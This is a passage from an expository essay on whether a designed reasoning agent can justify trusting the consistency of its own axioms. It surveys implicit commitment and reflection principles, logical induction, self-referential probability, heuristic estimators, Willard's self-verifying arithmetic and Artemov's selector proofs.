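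1. Take any formula A. For any particular numbers p and n, T proves "if p is the code of a T-proof of A(n), then A(n)". If p is such a code, T proves A(n), and therefore the conditional. If p is not, T can verify this by calculation, and the conditional follows again.
2. Let T′ be T with all these conditionals as extra axioms. T already proves each of them, so T′ has the same theorems as T.
3. The weak arithmetic proves that every one of these conditionals is an axiom of T′, because we defined T′ that way. By Generalisation, I(T′) contains "for all p and n, if p is the code of a T-proof of A(n), then A(n)". This is uniform reflection for A.
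4. The weak arithmetic also proves that a fast program can turn T′-proofs into T-proofs. By Invariance, everything in I(T′) is also in I(T), including uniform reflection for A.

The two axioms don't force any further commitments, since T's theorems and uniform reflection together already satisfy both.

We need both axioms. Invariance holds even if accepting T commits us only to what T proves. Generalisation adds nothing when T takes its axioms from an ordinary scheme, as PA does with induction. We get the extra strength by applying Generalisation to T′, whose new axioms mention codes of proofs, and then using Invariance to bring the result back to T.

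Invariance seems easier to resist than Generalisation. Someone who accepts PA's induction axioms accepts them all together, because she sees why induction works for any property. This makes Generalisation plausible for PA. But her only reason to accept the new axioms of T′ all together is that T proves each of them, and this is a good reason only if she already trusts what T proves. Under Invariance, accepting T gives her the same commitments as accepting T′, so Invariance already includes the trust that the thesis was supposed to explain.

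### Theories that seem complete in themselves

Dean objects that some people accept a theory for reasons that support nothing beyond it. He calls a theory epistemically stable if there is a coherent rationale for accepting it that does not require accepting statements the theory cannot prove.

One of Dean's examples is finitism, which allows reasoning only about finite objects and the operations we can construct on them. William Tait argued in 1981 that this view justifies exactly the theorems of primitive recursive arithmetic. A finitist can see that each particular definition of a function in this theory is legitimate. But she has no general concept of a function, so she cannot even state that all such definitions are legitimate. If accepting the theory committed her to uniform reflection, then by Kreisel and Lévy's result it would commit her to all of PA.

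Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA captures the arithmetical truths we can perceive from our grasp of the natural numbers. To see that Gödel's unprovable sentence is true, we also need the concept of provability and the belief that PA is consistent. Isaacson concludes that Gödel's sentence is not purely arithmetical, and that accepting PA gives us no reason to add that sentence as an axiom.

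*The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (Nicolai and Piazza, 2018) adds the case of Edward Nelson, who distrusted even the assumption that powers such as $2^n$ always exist. A theory that met his standards would be weaker than EA, and he would not accept EA as one of its implicit commitments.

These examples count against an obligation to accept the consistency of a theory one accepts, but not against a permission to do so. Horsten agrees with Dean that a finitist can accept her theory without going on to accept its consistency. She would reject the induction in stage 1 because it is not a finitist proof, and Horsten does not think this makes her irrational.

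Brauer replies that his version of the thesis doesn't apply to Tait's finitist, because she cannot grasp her theory as a whole under any description. He concedes to Isaacson that a creature could understand numbers well enough to accept PA but lack the general concept of a proof. He therefore restricts the thesis to reasoners who have that concept, a concept that thousands of mathematics students acquire every year.

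Nicolai and Piazza keep the obligation but narrow it. They hold that anyone who accepts T must also accept a "semantic core", a fixed set of principles about truth that includes the truth of T's axioms. Any further commitments depend on why the person accepts T. For example, Feferman's reasons for accepting PA also support reflection principles, but Isaacson's don't.

The core yields no new theorems of arithmetic, not even Con(T). True axioms can't lead to a contradiction, but proving Con(T) from their truth requires showing by induction that every line of every proof is true, and the core doesn't include induction for statements about truth. So although the core is compatible with Dean's examples, it doesn't prove the consistency statement that the designer wanted.

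### Reflecting too much

Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, discusses what he calls the overthinking objection to the implicit commitment thesis. A reasonable theory might become inconsistent when we add the reflection principles to which it supposedly commits us. The thesis would then forbid us to accept that theory.

PA with an added truth predicate is a better example than PA + ¬Con(PA), which is unsound and so not reasonable. The rules for the predicate, such as "not-A is true exactly when A is not true", apply even to sentences that themselves contain the word "true". The theory is a natural choice for proving that logic preserves truth, and it proves no arithmetical sentence that PA doesn't.

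Suppose we add the axiom that everything this theory proves is true, then do the same for the enlarged theory, and so on. After any finite number of steps, the theory still proves only true sentences of arithmetic. But if we combine the theories from all the finite steps and add the same kind of axiom for the combined theory, the result is inconsistent.

Halbach's next example is a theory with an infinite series of truth predicates, each of which applies only to sentences built from later ones. This theory also proves only true sentences of arithmetic, yet adding uniform reflection makes it inconsistent. The inconsistency can therefore arise even when no truth predicate applies to sentences that contain it.

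A defender of the thesis can deny that these theories are reasonable, but must then explain what is wrong with them. Halbach does not settle the question, and is still looking for natural theories that become inconsistent only after many rounds of ordinary reflection. Neither example is a reason to worry about PA, because if PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers, so is every instance of uniform reflection for PA.

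Halbach suspects that "implicit commitment is a delusion". When we think about a familiar theory like PA, we quickly assume that some structure satisfies it, or we adopt a theory of truth. We then construct an informal soundness proof, forget what we added, and conclude that the commitment was there all along. This description fits Brauer's argument quite well, because the argument's premise about what follows from the axioms is such an addition.

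Halbach also thinks Horsten's claim is too bold, because PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent but incompatible with the statement of its own consistency. Horsten can reply that his argument is about theories we know, and nobody can know a false theory. But Halbach wants the thesis to apply only under conditions that the person who accepts the theory can check. Someone who sincerely accepted PA + ¬Con(PA) could go through the same stages of reflection without being able to tell that the theory was false.

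### Choosing a theory for another reasoner

Horsten, Brauer and Halbach discuss people who accept a theory and reason in it themselves. A designer chooses a theory for another reasoner and is responsible for what that reasoner does, so applying their arguments to the designer goes beyond what they claim.

The designer must still be at least as confident in Con(T) as in the truth of all T's axioms together, because T is consistent if they are all true. But high confidence in each axiom separately doesn't guarantee high confidence in all of them. If a designer were 99.9% sure of each of a thousand axioms, and the chance of each being true were independent of the others, the chance that all were true would be only about 37%. The designer therefore needs a reason to trust the axioms as a whole, such as a clear picture of the numbers they describe.

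But this obligation provides no new evidence for Con(T). A designer who decides that Con(T) is only 95% likely must lower their confidence in the axioms to 95% or less, instead of using the axioms to argue for Con(T). If the designer trusts PA because its axioms seem true of the natural numbers, that reason already supports Con(PA). Counting implicit commitment as a separate reason would count that support twice.

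Permission to use ZFC is less useful to the designer than to the mathematician, who can use it until someone finds a contradiction and lose little if someone does. A machine may take an irreversible action before the contradiction is found. An entitlement also doesn't give the designer a probability that ZFC is consistent. Before Russell found a contradiction in Frege's axioms, Frege had no strong reason to think them inconsistent and arguably nothing more secure to justify them with, so he seems to have met Wright's conditions for entitlement. An entitlement that Frege could claim for inconsistent axioms is a poor basis for risking a million points on ZFC.

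It also matters who bears the risk. The people affected by the machine may not accept T, and it is hard to see why the designer's right to trust T without evidence should satisfy them. Horsten notes that we can inspect a watch before relying on it, but we cannot step outside all our beliefs to check that there is an external world. Choosing a theory for a machine is more like relying on the watch, because the designer can compare T with weaker theories and examine its record. The designer should therefore not rely on entitlement where they could check.

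Reflection is in one respect easier for the designer than for Horsten's mathematician, who can only infer from examples that she accepts nothing beyond PA. The designer can read the machine's axioms in its program, and so can tell that Con(T) would be new to the machine and decide whether to add it.

A general rule to adopt reflection for whatever theory the machine currently accepts would be riskier. Halbach's examples show that such a rule can lead from a harmless theory to an inconsistent one, so the designer would have to check every theory the machine could reach, as well as the one it starts with.

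The designer also needs an argument that fits the machine's task. Horsten defends a right to believe that a theory is consistent, and doesn't claim that the same process leads to stronger reflection principles. The agent that waits for its password-recovery program needs a 1-consistent theory, so even if Horsten is right, his argument doesn't entitle the designer to let the agent wait.

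## Can a reasoner learn from experience to trust its own theory?

So far, only the designer has had a degree of confidence in the base theory. The machine has axioms and an action rule, but it can't express that its axioms are probably consistent. A machine that reasons with probabilities could start out 90% sure of Con(T) and grow surer as it fails to find a contradiction, without needing Con(T) as an axiom. Gödel's theorem allows it to assign Con(T) a probability of 99%, because the theorem only rules out a proof of Con(T) in T.

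### Why ordinary probability theory is no help

Suppose you know which program a computer is running but not what it will print. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons for this. The input may depend on a coin toss you did not see, and no amount of thinking will reveal how the coin landed. Or you may know the input but not have done the calculation, for example if the program prints whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. In that case, you can eventually work out the answer by thinking.

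Probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is 7. Arithmetic proves this, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and you would have to be as sure that the digit is 7 as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. By the same law, every theorem must have probability 1 from the start.

A reasoner that obeyed this law could not learn from a search for contradictions. If PA is consistent, a finite calculation can confirm that no PA-proof of 0 = 1 has fewer than a million symbols. That result is a theorem, so it already has probability 1, and confirming it cannot change any other probability. The designer who treated the lack of contradictions so far as evidence assumed that a reasoner can be unsure whether a short one exists. If PA is 1-consistent, it proves neither Con(PA) nor its negation,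 so the laws of probability allow Con(PA) any probability from 0 to 1.

### A reasoner that knows its own probabilities

A reasoner that trusts itself also needs sentences about its own probabilities, and these can bring back the liar paradox. At a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to allow such sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that no such theory can define its own truth.

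Suppose the reasoner's language includes a symbol P for its own probabilities. Ideally, whenever the probability P(A) of a sentence A lies in some range, the reasoner would be certain that it does. But this is impossible for the sentence G, "you assign this sentence less than 30 percent". If the reasoner assigned G less than 30 percent, it would be certain that it did, and so certain that G is true. If it assigned G 30 percent or more, it would be certain of that too, and so would have to assign G a probability of zero.

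- If P(G) is below 0.3, the reasoner is certain of this. That is what G states, so P(G) is 1, which is not below 0.3.
- If P(G) is 0.3 or more, the reasoner is certain that G is false. So P(G) is 0, which is not 0.3 or more.

The solution is to require certainty only about open intervals, which exclude their endpoints. For any sentence A and any fractions a and b:

$$\text{if } a < P(A) < b, \text{ then } P(a < P(A) < b) = 1.$$

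Now P(G) can be exactly 0.3. The reasoner is certain that P(G) lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it can remain unsure whether P(G) is below 0.3. It gives that statement, which is equivalent to G, a probability of 0.3. No other value works. If P(G) were 0.4, for instance, the reasoner would be certain that P(G) lies strictly between 0.3 and 0.5, and therefore that G is false.

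The four used a fixed-point theorem to show that some P satisfies this principle for all sentences at once and also obeys the ordinary laws of probability. The reasoner is still slightly wrong about itself, because it assigns 30% probability to the false claim that P(G) is below 0.3. More seriously, the proof shows that P exists but not how to compute it. And since P obeys the ordinary laws, it gives every theorem probability 1 from the start, so it doesn't help with the digit of π. The principle also doesn't determine how probable Con(PA) should be.

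*How to express self-referential probability* instead adapts a method that Saul Kripke developed for defining truth. The adapted method can leave a sentence's probability anywhere from 0 to 1, which is of little use to a designer who needs to know whether it is above 98%.

### A market for sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues start with a reasoner that has limited time and revises its probabilities for sentences every day. They compare these probabilities to prices in a stock market. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Meanwhile, a slow process lists theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

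Traders are programs that try to profit from the prices. On day n, a trader may calculate for a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, before placing its orders. It doesn't have to prove a sentence before buying it, so a trader with a good rule of thumb for recognising theorems can buy them cheaply long before they appear on the list.

A trader's shares must be valued before anyone knows which sentences are true, so Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems listed so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each such labelling is a plausible world. A trader exploits the market if its net worth across plausible worlds can rise without limit but never falls below some fixed amount. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind exploits its prices.

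For example, suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents and a trader buys one a day. Until the theorem appears on the list, the trader might lose what it has spent. After that, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. A logical inductor therefore cannot leave the price at 50 cents.

The criterion also constrains the prices of sentences that PA can neither prove nor refute. Suppose Con(PA) costs 20 cents and its negation 30 cents. A trader that buys ten shares of each pays $5 for shares worth $10 in total, because exactly one of the two sentences is true in each plausible world. To prevent this, the sum of the two prices must approach $1. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* compares this with a market that pays out only when someone proves a sentence.

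According to the 2024 paper, a price in that simpler market would measure only whether a sentence is provable, so shares in Con(PA) and in its negation would both be worthless.

### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices. This is difficult because the prices depend on the traders' orders, which in turn depend on the prices. For example, the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents" is true if the price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false otherwise, so they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance their orders. The definition of a trader therefore requires orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 does neither at some price in between.

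The algorithm does three things each day:

1. It takes one more trader from a list of all possible traders. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could lose more than the copy's budget.
2. It combines the copies into a single firm. The copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars has its orders multiplied by $2^{-k-b}$, so the firm can never lose more than $2 in total. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.
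3. It searches for prices at which the firm's orders on day n gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the search succeeds. Any set of prices can be adjusted by raising the price of each share the firm wants to buy and lowering the price of each share it wants to sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit. The program tries one list of fractions after another until it gets close enough to such prices. The firm's gains over all days then add up to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., or $1. The firm therefore does not exploit the market, and so no trader does.

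### Learning that no short contradiction exists

Suppose a program can quickly write out a sequence of sentences that are all theorems. However long their proofs are, a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches $1. If the price kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could forever repeat the same trade, buying a share, waiting for the proof and making at least a cent. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received formulas without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before proving it.

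This applies to consistency. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and consider the sentence "no PA-proof of 0 = 1 has f(n) or fewer symbols". If PA is consistent, PA proves this sentence for every n, since a finite calculation confirms it. The sentence is also quick to write down, because it only has to describe f and n. So the inductor's probability for it on day n approaches 1, even if nobody could check all the proofs it covers. An inductor that uses PA can learn the same about ZFC, if ZFC is consistent.

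A program that trusted every theory until it saw a contradiction would also pass this test, but it would keep trusting many inconsistent theories for a very long time. By contrast, if a program can quickly list a sequence of inconsistent theories, the probability a logical inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are very long.

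The same reasoning yields a limited form of the reflection principle. For any sentence A and any length n, T can prove "if A has a T-proof of at most n symbols, then A" by a finite calculation. The inductor can learn to accept these conditionals without doing the calculations. If an agent has learned this pattern and is 99% sure that the assistant found a proof of A with fewer than a billion symbols, it can be about 99% sure of A without checking the proof.

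Logical induction also helps the agent that waits forever for its password-recovery program. If a program never halts, the inductor's probability that it will halt within f(n) steps approaches 0, even if the base theory falsely proves that the program will eventually halt. An agent that needs the password this year could therefore give up and ask the owner, while still almost certain that the program would find it one day.

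### Why Con(PA) does not become certain

If PA is consistent, however, the probability of Con(PA) does not approach 1, because PA does not prove it. This follows from a property Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism, which means that a sentence's probability approaches 1 only if the theory proves the sentence, and approaches 0 only if the theory refutes it.

To see why, suppose the price of Con(PA) approached $1, so that the price of its negation approached $0. A trader with $1 could buy one share of the negation for less than 50 cents, another for less than 25 cents, another for less than 12.5 cents and so on, without ever spending more than $1 in total. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so there is always a plausible world in which the negation is true and each share is worth $1. After a thousand purchases, the trader's shares are worth $1,000 in that world, and their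 value grows without limit as the trader buys more. The trader therefore exploits the market, which is impossible if the reasoner is a logical inductor.

The price of Con(PA) can still be $1 on particular days. Even if every price were set to $0 on day 23, the reasoner would still be a logical inductor, because a finite number of days with bad prices doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion. But the price of Con(PA) cannot stay at $1 or converge to it.

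If PA is consistent, this trader will never collect its winnings. It has them only in worlds with a nonstandard number, larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, that satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1". PA cannot rule out these worlds, even though it can prove for each ordinary number that it does not code such a proof. The inductor can therefore become almost certain that there is no contradiction below each particular bound, while leaving some probability for a contradiction beyond all of them.

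Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their theorems don't guarantee a particularly high limiting probability for Con(PA). They do show that this probability falls short of 1 by at least $C \cdot 2^{-k}$, where k is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a fixed positive number for each inductor. A short program can print Con(PA), so this minimum gap is larger for it than for most sentences.

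Whether a finite bound is enough depends on the task. The register agent only needs to know that T has no short contradictions, because a short proof of a wrong product could be combined with a short calculation of the right one to give a short contradiction. But if T falsely proved that the signalling program never sends two trains onto the same track, deriving a contradiction would require following the program to the first collision, which might lie beyond any bound chosen in advance unless the claim includes a time limit.

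Other methods face a similar limit. In 1964, Haim Gaifman studied how a reasoner could become certain of a true general claim as it works through all of its instances. Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable method can do this for every such claim and also have probabilities that become logically consistent in the limit. If the designer adds Con(PA) to the base theory, the price of Con(PA) will approach $1, but the consistency of the enlarged theory will be uncertain in the same way.

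### Trusting one's later beliefs

A logical inductor also learns to trust its own future probabilities. Its price for a sentence today comes to match the price it expects to set later, so it does not expect to change its mind in any particular direction. The self-trust theorem states, roughly, that

$$P_{\text{now}}(A \text{, given that } P_{\text{later}}(A) > p) \gtrsim p.$$

An inductor's probability for A, given that it will later assign A more than 95%, is about 95% or higher, even if its current probability for A is low.

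This resembles the reflection principle, with "I will believe A" in place of "T proves A". The theorem has to allow for sentences like B, "my later probability for B will be below 50%". If the later probability is 50% or more, B is false, so the inductor should not give B a probability of 50% in that case. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "above p" with a gradual one, which counts a case fully only when the later probability exceeds p by a small margin. As with the open intervals in the 2013 result, the inductor cannot settle exactly which side of 50% its probability for B is on. That probability gets so close to 50% that no trader can profit by guessing the side.

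However, trusting one's later beliefs is different from trusting T. If T proves that a search will succeed when it won't, the inductor's later probability for success will still be close to 1, and self-trust will only make the inductor adopt this mistake sooner.

### What the inductor takes for granted

Garrabrant and colleagues prove these properties assuming that the base theory is consistent. If it is inconsistent, the list of theorems eventually contains a contradiction. After that, no plausible worlds remain, so no trader can make unlimited gains in one. Every sequence of prices then meets the criterion, even one that values 0 = 1 at $1 forever. The criterion therefore offers no protection in the case the designer is most worried about.

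A logical inductor can't be relied on to correct a false axiom, even when its axioms are consistent. Suppose PA is consistent and an inductor uses PA + ¬Con(PA). For any computable f, it learns that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols. But because ¬Con(PA) is an axiom, its price still approaches $1, so the inductor becomes nearly certain that a contradiction exists, however many searches fail to find one.

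The designer can at least choose a weak base theory and have the inductor learn about stronger ones. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor that starts with only the rules of logic will give a positive probability to all of ZFC's axioms holding together. But that probability may be tiny, and nothing makes it approach 1. If the designer conditions the inductor on PA's axioms, it behaves like an inductor built on PA, and its good behaviour again depends on PA being consistent.

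Speed is the other problem. The theorems describe what happens eventually but give no useful guarantee of when. A designer who sees a price of 99.9% therefore cannot tell whether it reflects what the inductor has learned or an early mistake it hasn't yet corrected. The algorithm is also extremely slow. To test a single list of prices for forty unrelated sentences, it may have to consider over a trillion combinations of true and false. And all the copies of trader number 1,000 together can risk only $2^{-999}$ dollars, so even an excellent strategy may need a very long run of profits before it affects prices.

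Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also cannot decide which questions to spend time on, as an agent with a deadline would need to.

### Estimates that new arguments can overturn

A logical inductor learns from patterns in which sentences turn out to be theorems. Mathematicians also make estimates by reasoning about why a claim should be true. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) looks for a general method of doing this. Its main example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two.

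A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Nobody knows exactly how the primality of x is related to that of x + 2. If we treat them as independent, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. This estimate grows without limit as N increases, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes.

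The estimate is defeasible, meaning that a new argument can overturn it. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, until we notice that one number in each pair is even. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30%, but without a proof we cannot exclude a more drastic one. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of them. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they judged the arguments themselves.

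A proposed program called a heuristic estimator would take a claim and a set of arguments and return a best guess. A proof checker can't confirm a claim without a proof, but the estimator would always give an answer and revise it when given a better argument. Its estimates should agree with any proofs it is given, and irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change them. It should treat quantities as independent unless an argument connects them, and its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms.

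Simple candidates fail. One such estimator always picks the midpoint between the lowest and highest values that anyone has proved possible. If A and B are unknown quantities that are each 0 or 1, then exactly one of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) is 1, so they add up to 1. But the estimator may give each product 1/2, for a total of 2. Christiano and colleagues list six desirable properties and know of no estimator that has them all.

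Consistency would be hard for such a program to assess. A crude estimator that treats "for every number" as an endless series of independent claims gives almost every general claim a probability of 0, and Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, is a general claim. The program would need an argument that connects the cases, for example that PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth.

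A defeasible estimator, which can revise its estimates in light of new arguments, might be able to trust itself without running into Löb's theorem. Suppose it accepts "if I give A a high estimate, A is probably true". In Löb's proof, the corresponding assumption about provability leads to a proof of A, which no later discovery can undo. But if the estimator's only argument for A is that it trusts itself, it could find a further argument that shows this and return to its earlier guess. Löb's proof therefore doesn't carry over directly, but this doesn't show that a self-trusting estimator exists. If the estimator treats proofs as final, Löb's theorem still limits what those proofs can establish about one another.

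Even if an estimator worked, the designer could not compare its output with the 98% threshold. The argument about primes that differ by one gave probability 1 to a false conclusion because its probabilities accounted for chance but not for the possibility of a better argument. Christiano and colleagues also expect that valid arguments will sometimes make an estimate worse, so giving an estimator more arguments about Con(T) will not always bring its estimate closer to the truth.

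## Can a different logic or a different statement of consistency remove the need for the assumption?

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to theories with enough arithmetic and to consistency stated in the ordinary way. Logicians have tried to avoid this limit by weakening the arithmetic, stating consistency differently or changing the logic. If one of these methods gave the agent a trustworthy proof that its own theory is consistent, the designer would no longer have to assume consistency.

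### Arithmetic without multiplication

Adding the axiom "this very theory is consistent" to PA gives the inconsistent theory BAD. Dan Willard found weaker theories that can include such an axiom and remain consistent, and brought his results together in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011). Such a theory proves its own consistency in one line, by citing the axiom.

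Willard's best-known theories prove that every two numbers have a sum, but not that every two numbers have a product. They replace multiplication with operations such as subtraction and division, whose results are never larger than the largest input, and define "x × y = z" in terms of division. An agent using such a theory can still prove individual products, such as 2 × 6 = 12.

This matters because repeated multiplication produces long numbers very quickly. Doubling 2 n times gives a number with about n binary digits, while squaring it n times gives one with about $2^n$. The proof of Gödel's theorem turns proofs into longer proofs, and the theory has to prove that these longer proofs have code numbers. Willard's theories cannot prove that such large numbers always exist, so the argument that makes BAD inconsistent cannot be carried out in them.

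Even these theories prove only that tableau proofs from their axioms are free of contradictions, not that ordinary proofs are. A tableau proof of A starts from not-A and breaks it into simpler parts until every case contains a contradiction. It cannot use lemmas, which makes some proofs far too long to write out. To cover ordinary proofs, Willard had to weaken the arithmetic further. The table shows the most that natural theories of each kind can prove.

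| Strongest operation that provably always has a result | What the theory can prove about itself |
|---|---|
| None, not even x + 1 | No ordinary proof reaches a contradiction |
| x + y | No tableau proof reaches a contradiction |
| x × y | Neither |

Pavel Pudlák proved that a consistent theory of arithmetic containing Q cannot prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs if a program can list its axioms. Fedor Pakhomov's *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) cites this theorem and constructs a set theory to which it does not apply. The paper also mentions a theory by Karl-Georg Niebergall that contains PA and proves a natural statement of its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, no program can list that theory's axioms, so a machine could not use it.

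The designer can add any true claim of the form "this never happens" to Willard's theories as an axiom without making them inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, this includes Con(ZFC). The theories mainly lose claims that something exists. For example, suppose an axiom states that if y = x × x, then no request of length x is still waiting after y steps. In PA, it follows that the server answers every request, but in Willard's theory it doesn't, because the agent cannot prove that x × x exists for every x.

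The one-line consistency proof is no evidence of consistency, since BAD has one too. The evidence is Willard's own argument, in ordinary arithmetic, that his theories are consistent. A designer who relies on this argument has to trust more arithmetic than the agent uses.

### A separate proof for every number

Sergei Artemov keeps PA and changes the statement of consistency. In *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) and several later papers, he argues that Con(PA) distorts what Hilbert meant by consistency. The code of a real proof is always an ordinary number, but PA cannot rule out structures that also contain nonstandard numbers, and in those structures "for every number" in Con(PA) covers the nonstandard numbers too. Artemov therefore replaces Con(PA) with an infinite series of claims C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, where C(n) is the claim that n is not the code of a PA-proof of 0 = 1.

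PA proves each of these claims by calculation, but Artemov wants a single finite proof that covers the whole series. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2024) calls this a selector proof. It consists of a program, called the selector, that turns any number n into a PA-proof of C(n), together with a PA-proof that the selector always succeeds.

He points out that mathematicians already reason this way. To show in arithmetic that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they give a rule for calculating its coefficients. For any particular pair, the rule also yields a proof that the result is correct.

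The selector for PA's consistency works as follows when n is the code of a PA-proof:

1. It finds the most complex formula in the proof.
2. It writes down a formula that defines truth for sentences up to that complexity. PA has such a formula for each level, though not one for all levels.
3. It proves in PA that every line of the given proof is true in this sense.
4. It proves that 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, so the given proof does not end in 0 = 1.

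A simpler example is the theory $T_\omega$, built by starting from PA and adding Con($T_n$) to each stage $T_n$ to get the next. Any proof in $T_\omega$ uses finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some stage $T_n$. Since Con($T_n$) is an axiom of $T_\omega$, the proof cannot end in 0 = 1. When Moshe Vardi asked in 2021 what was wrong with this argument, Artemov answered that it was a perfectly good selector proof.

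### Does the selector prove consistency?

Nobody disputes that PA proves "for every n, the selector's output is a PA-proof of C(n)". PA was already known to prove "for every n, PA proves C(n)", by a two-case argument that Weaver took from Feferman. This argument also yields a selector and meets the formal definition of a selector proof. But Artemov doesn't accept it as a proof of consistency, because if n did code a contradiction, the selector would use that contradiction to produce a fake proof of C(n).

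The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck objected in a mailing-list discussion, *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), that the formal theorem establishes very little. Heck's example was PA with the added axiom 0 = 1. This theory is obviously inconsistent, yet a small part of PA proves that, for every n, the theory proves that n is not the code of a contradiction in it. Artemov (2019) accepted the mathematics but replied that he had never proposed such a statement as a definition of consistency. Heck answered that Artemov's informal argument was just an informal proof of the same kind of statement.

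In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) says that the informal argument has to convince us that no PA-proof ends in 0 = 1, and that it would fail if PA were inconsistent. Formalizing the argument in PA then shows that it used no assumptions beyond PA's axioms. He concedes that we cannot tell a genuine selector from a fake one from the formal part alone, but notes that the usual approach also needs an informal judgement to reject Rosser's provable "consistency" sentence.

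Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows exactly how much the formal part proves. If a program can check F(n) for each n, then T has a selector proof of the series F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then F(n) holds for every n". For the series about T's own consistency, T therefore only has to prove the tautology "if T is consistent, then T is consistent". Gadsby takes no side on Artemov's philosophical claim, and warns that selectors found this way may be of the kind Artemov rejects.

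The result also explains a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire had found independently. PA has no selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, because PA cannot prove that if PA is consistent, then this stronger theory is too.

Critics object to the step from "for every n, PA proves C(n)" to "for every n, C(n)". This step assumes that what PA proves is true, a principle called reflection, which PA does not supply. They also see no reason to read "for every number" differently in Con(PA) than in any other sentence of arithmetic.

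Artemov replies that he doesn't need the general sentence. For any particular n, the selector outputs a proof of C(n) with a particular code number m. PA does prove "if m is the code of a PA-proof of C(n), then C(n)", as it does for every particular code number. PA therefore proves C(n), and in his view consistency is just the series of claims C(n).

This gives us each C(n), but PA could already prove each one by calculation. We needed a proof that they are all true. PA can express "every claim in the series is true" in a single sentence, and by a theorem in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (Artemov, 2025), PA proves that this sentence is equivalent to Con(PA). So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that every claim in the series is true, even though it proves that every claim has a proof. Artemov instead takes the equivalence to show that the series is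 a faithful way of stating consistency.

Artemov (2025) concludes in *Non-Compact Proofs* that Gödel's theorem rules out only selectors whose outputs all use axioms from one finite part of PA. PA proves reflection for each finite part of itself, so with such a selector it could go on to prove the general claim, Con(PA), as Gadsby observed. But a consistent PA cannot prove Con(PA). A selector for PA's consistency therefore has to use more and more induction axioms as the proofs it examines become more complex.

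Artemov's result would change little for the agent, although he claims that it removes a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. The agent only has to read the last line of a particular proof to confirm that it doesn't end in 0 = 1. Since selector proofs add no theorems to PA, the agent still cannot accept its assistant's report without seeing the proof. Artemov writes that the value of a selector proof depends on how much we trust T. He claims that someone who trusts T can establish its consistency without trusting any further axioms, and so avoids the endless sequence of stronger theories.

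### Ruling out short contradictions

The truth definitions in Artemov's selector have another use. For any particular n, PA can prove "no PA-proof of 0 = 1 has fewer than n symbols" with a proof that works by checking every shorter string, but the number of strings grows exponentially with n. With an alphabet of only two symbols, there are more than $10^{300}$ strings of length 1,000.

Pudlák showed that PA has much shorter proofs of these sentences, and that the length of these proofs grows no faster than a fixed power of n. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* explains that a proof with fewer than n symbols can contain only formulas of limited complexity, so a truth definition for formulas of that complexity is enough. PA can then show, without listing the proofs one by one, that every line of such a proof is true.

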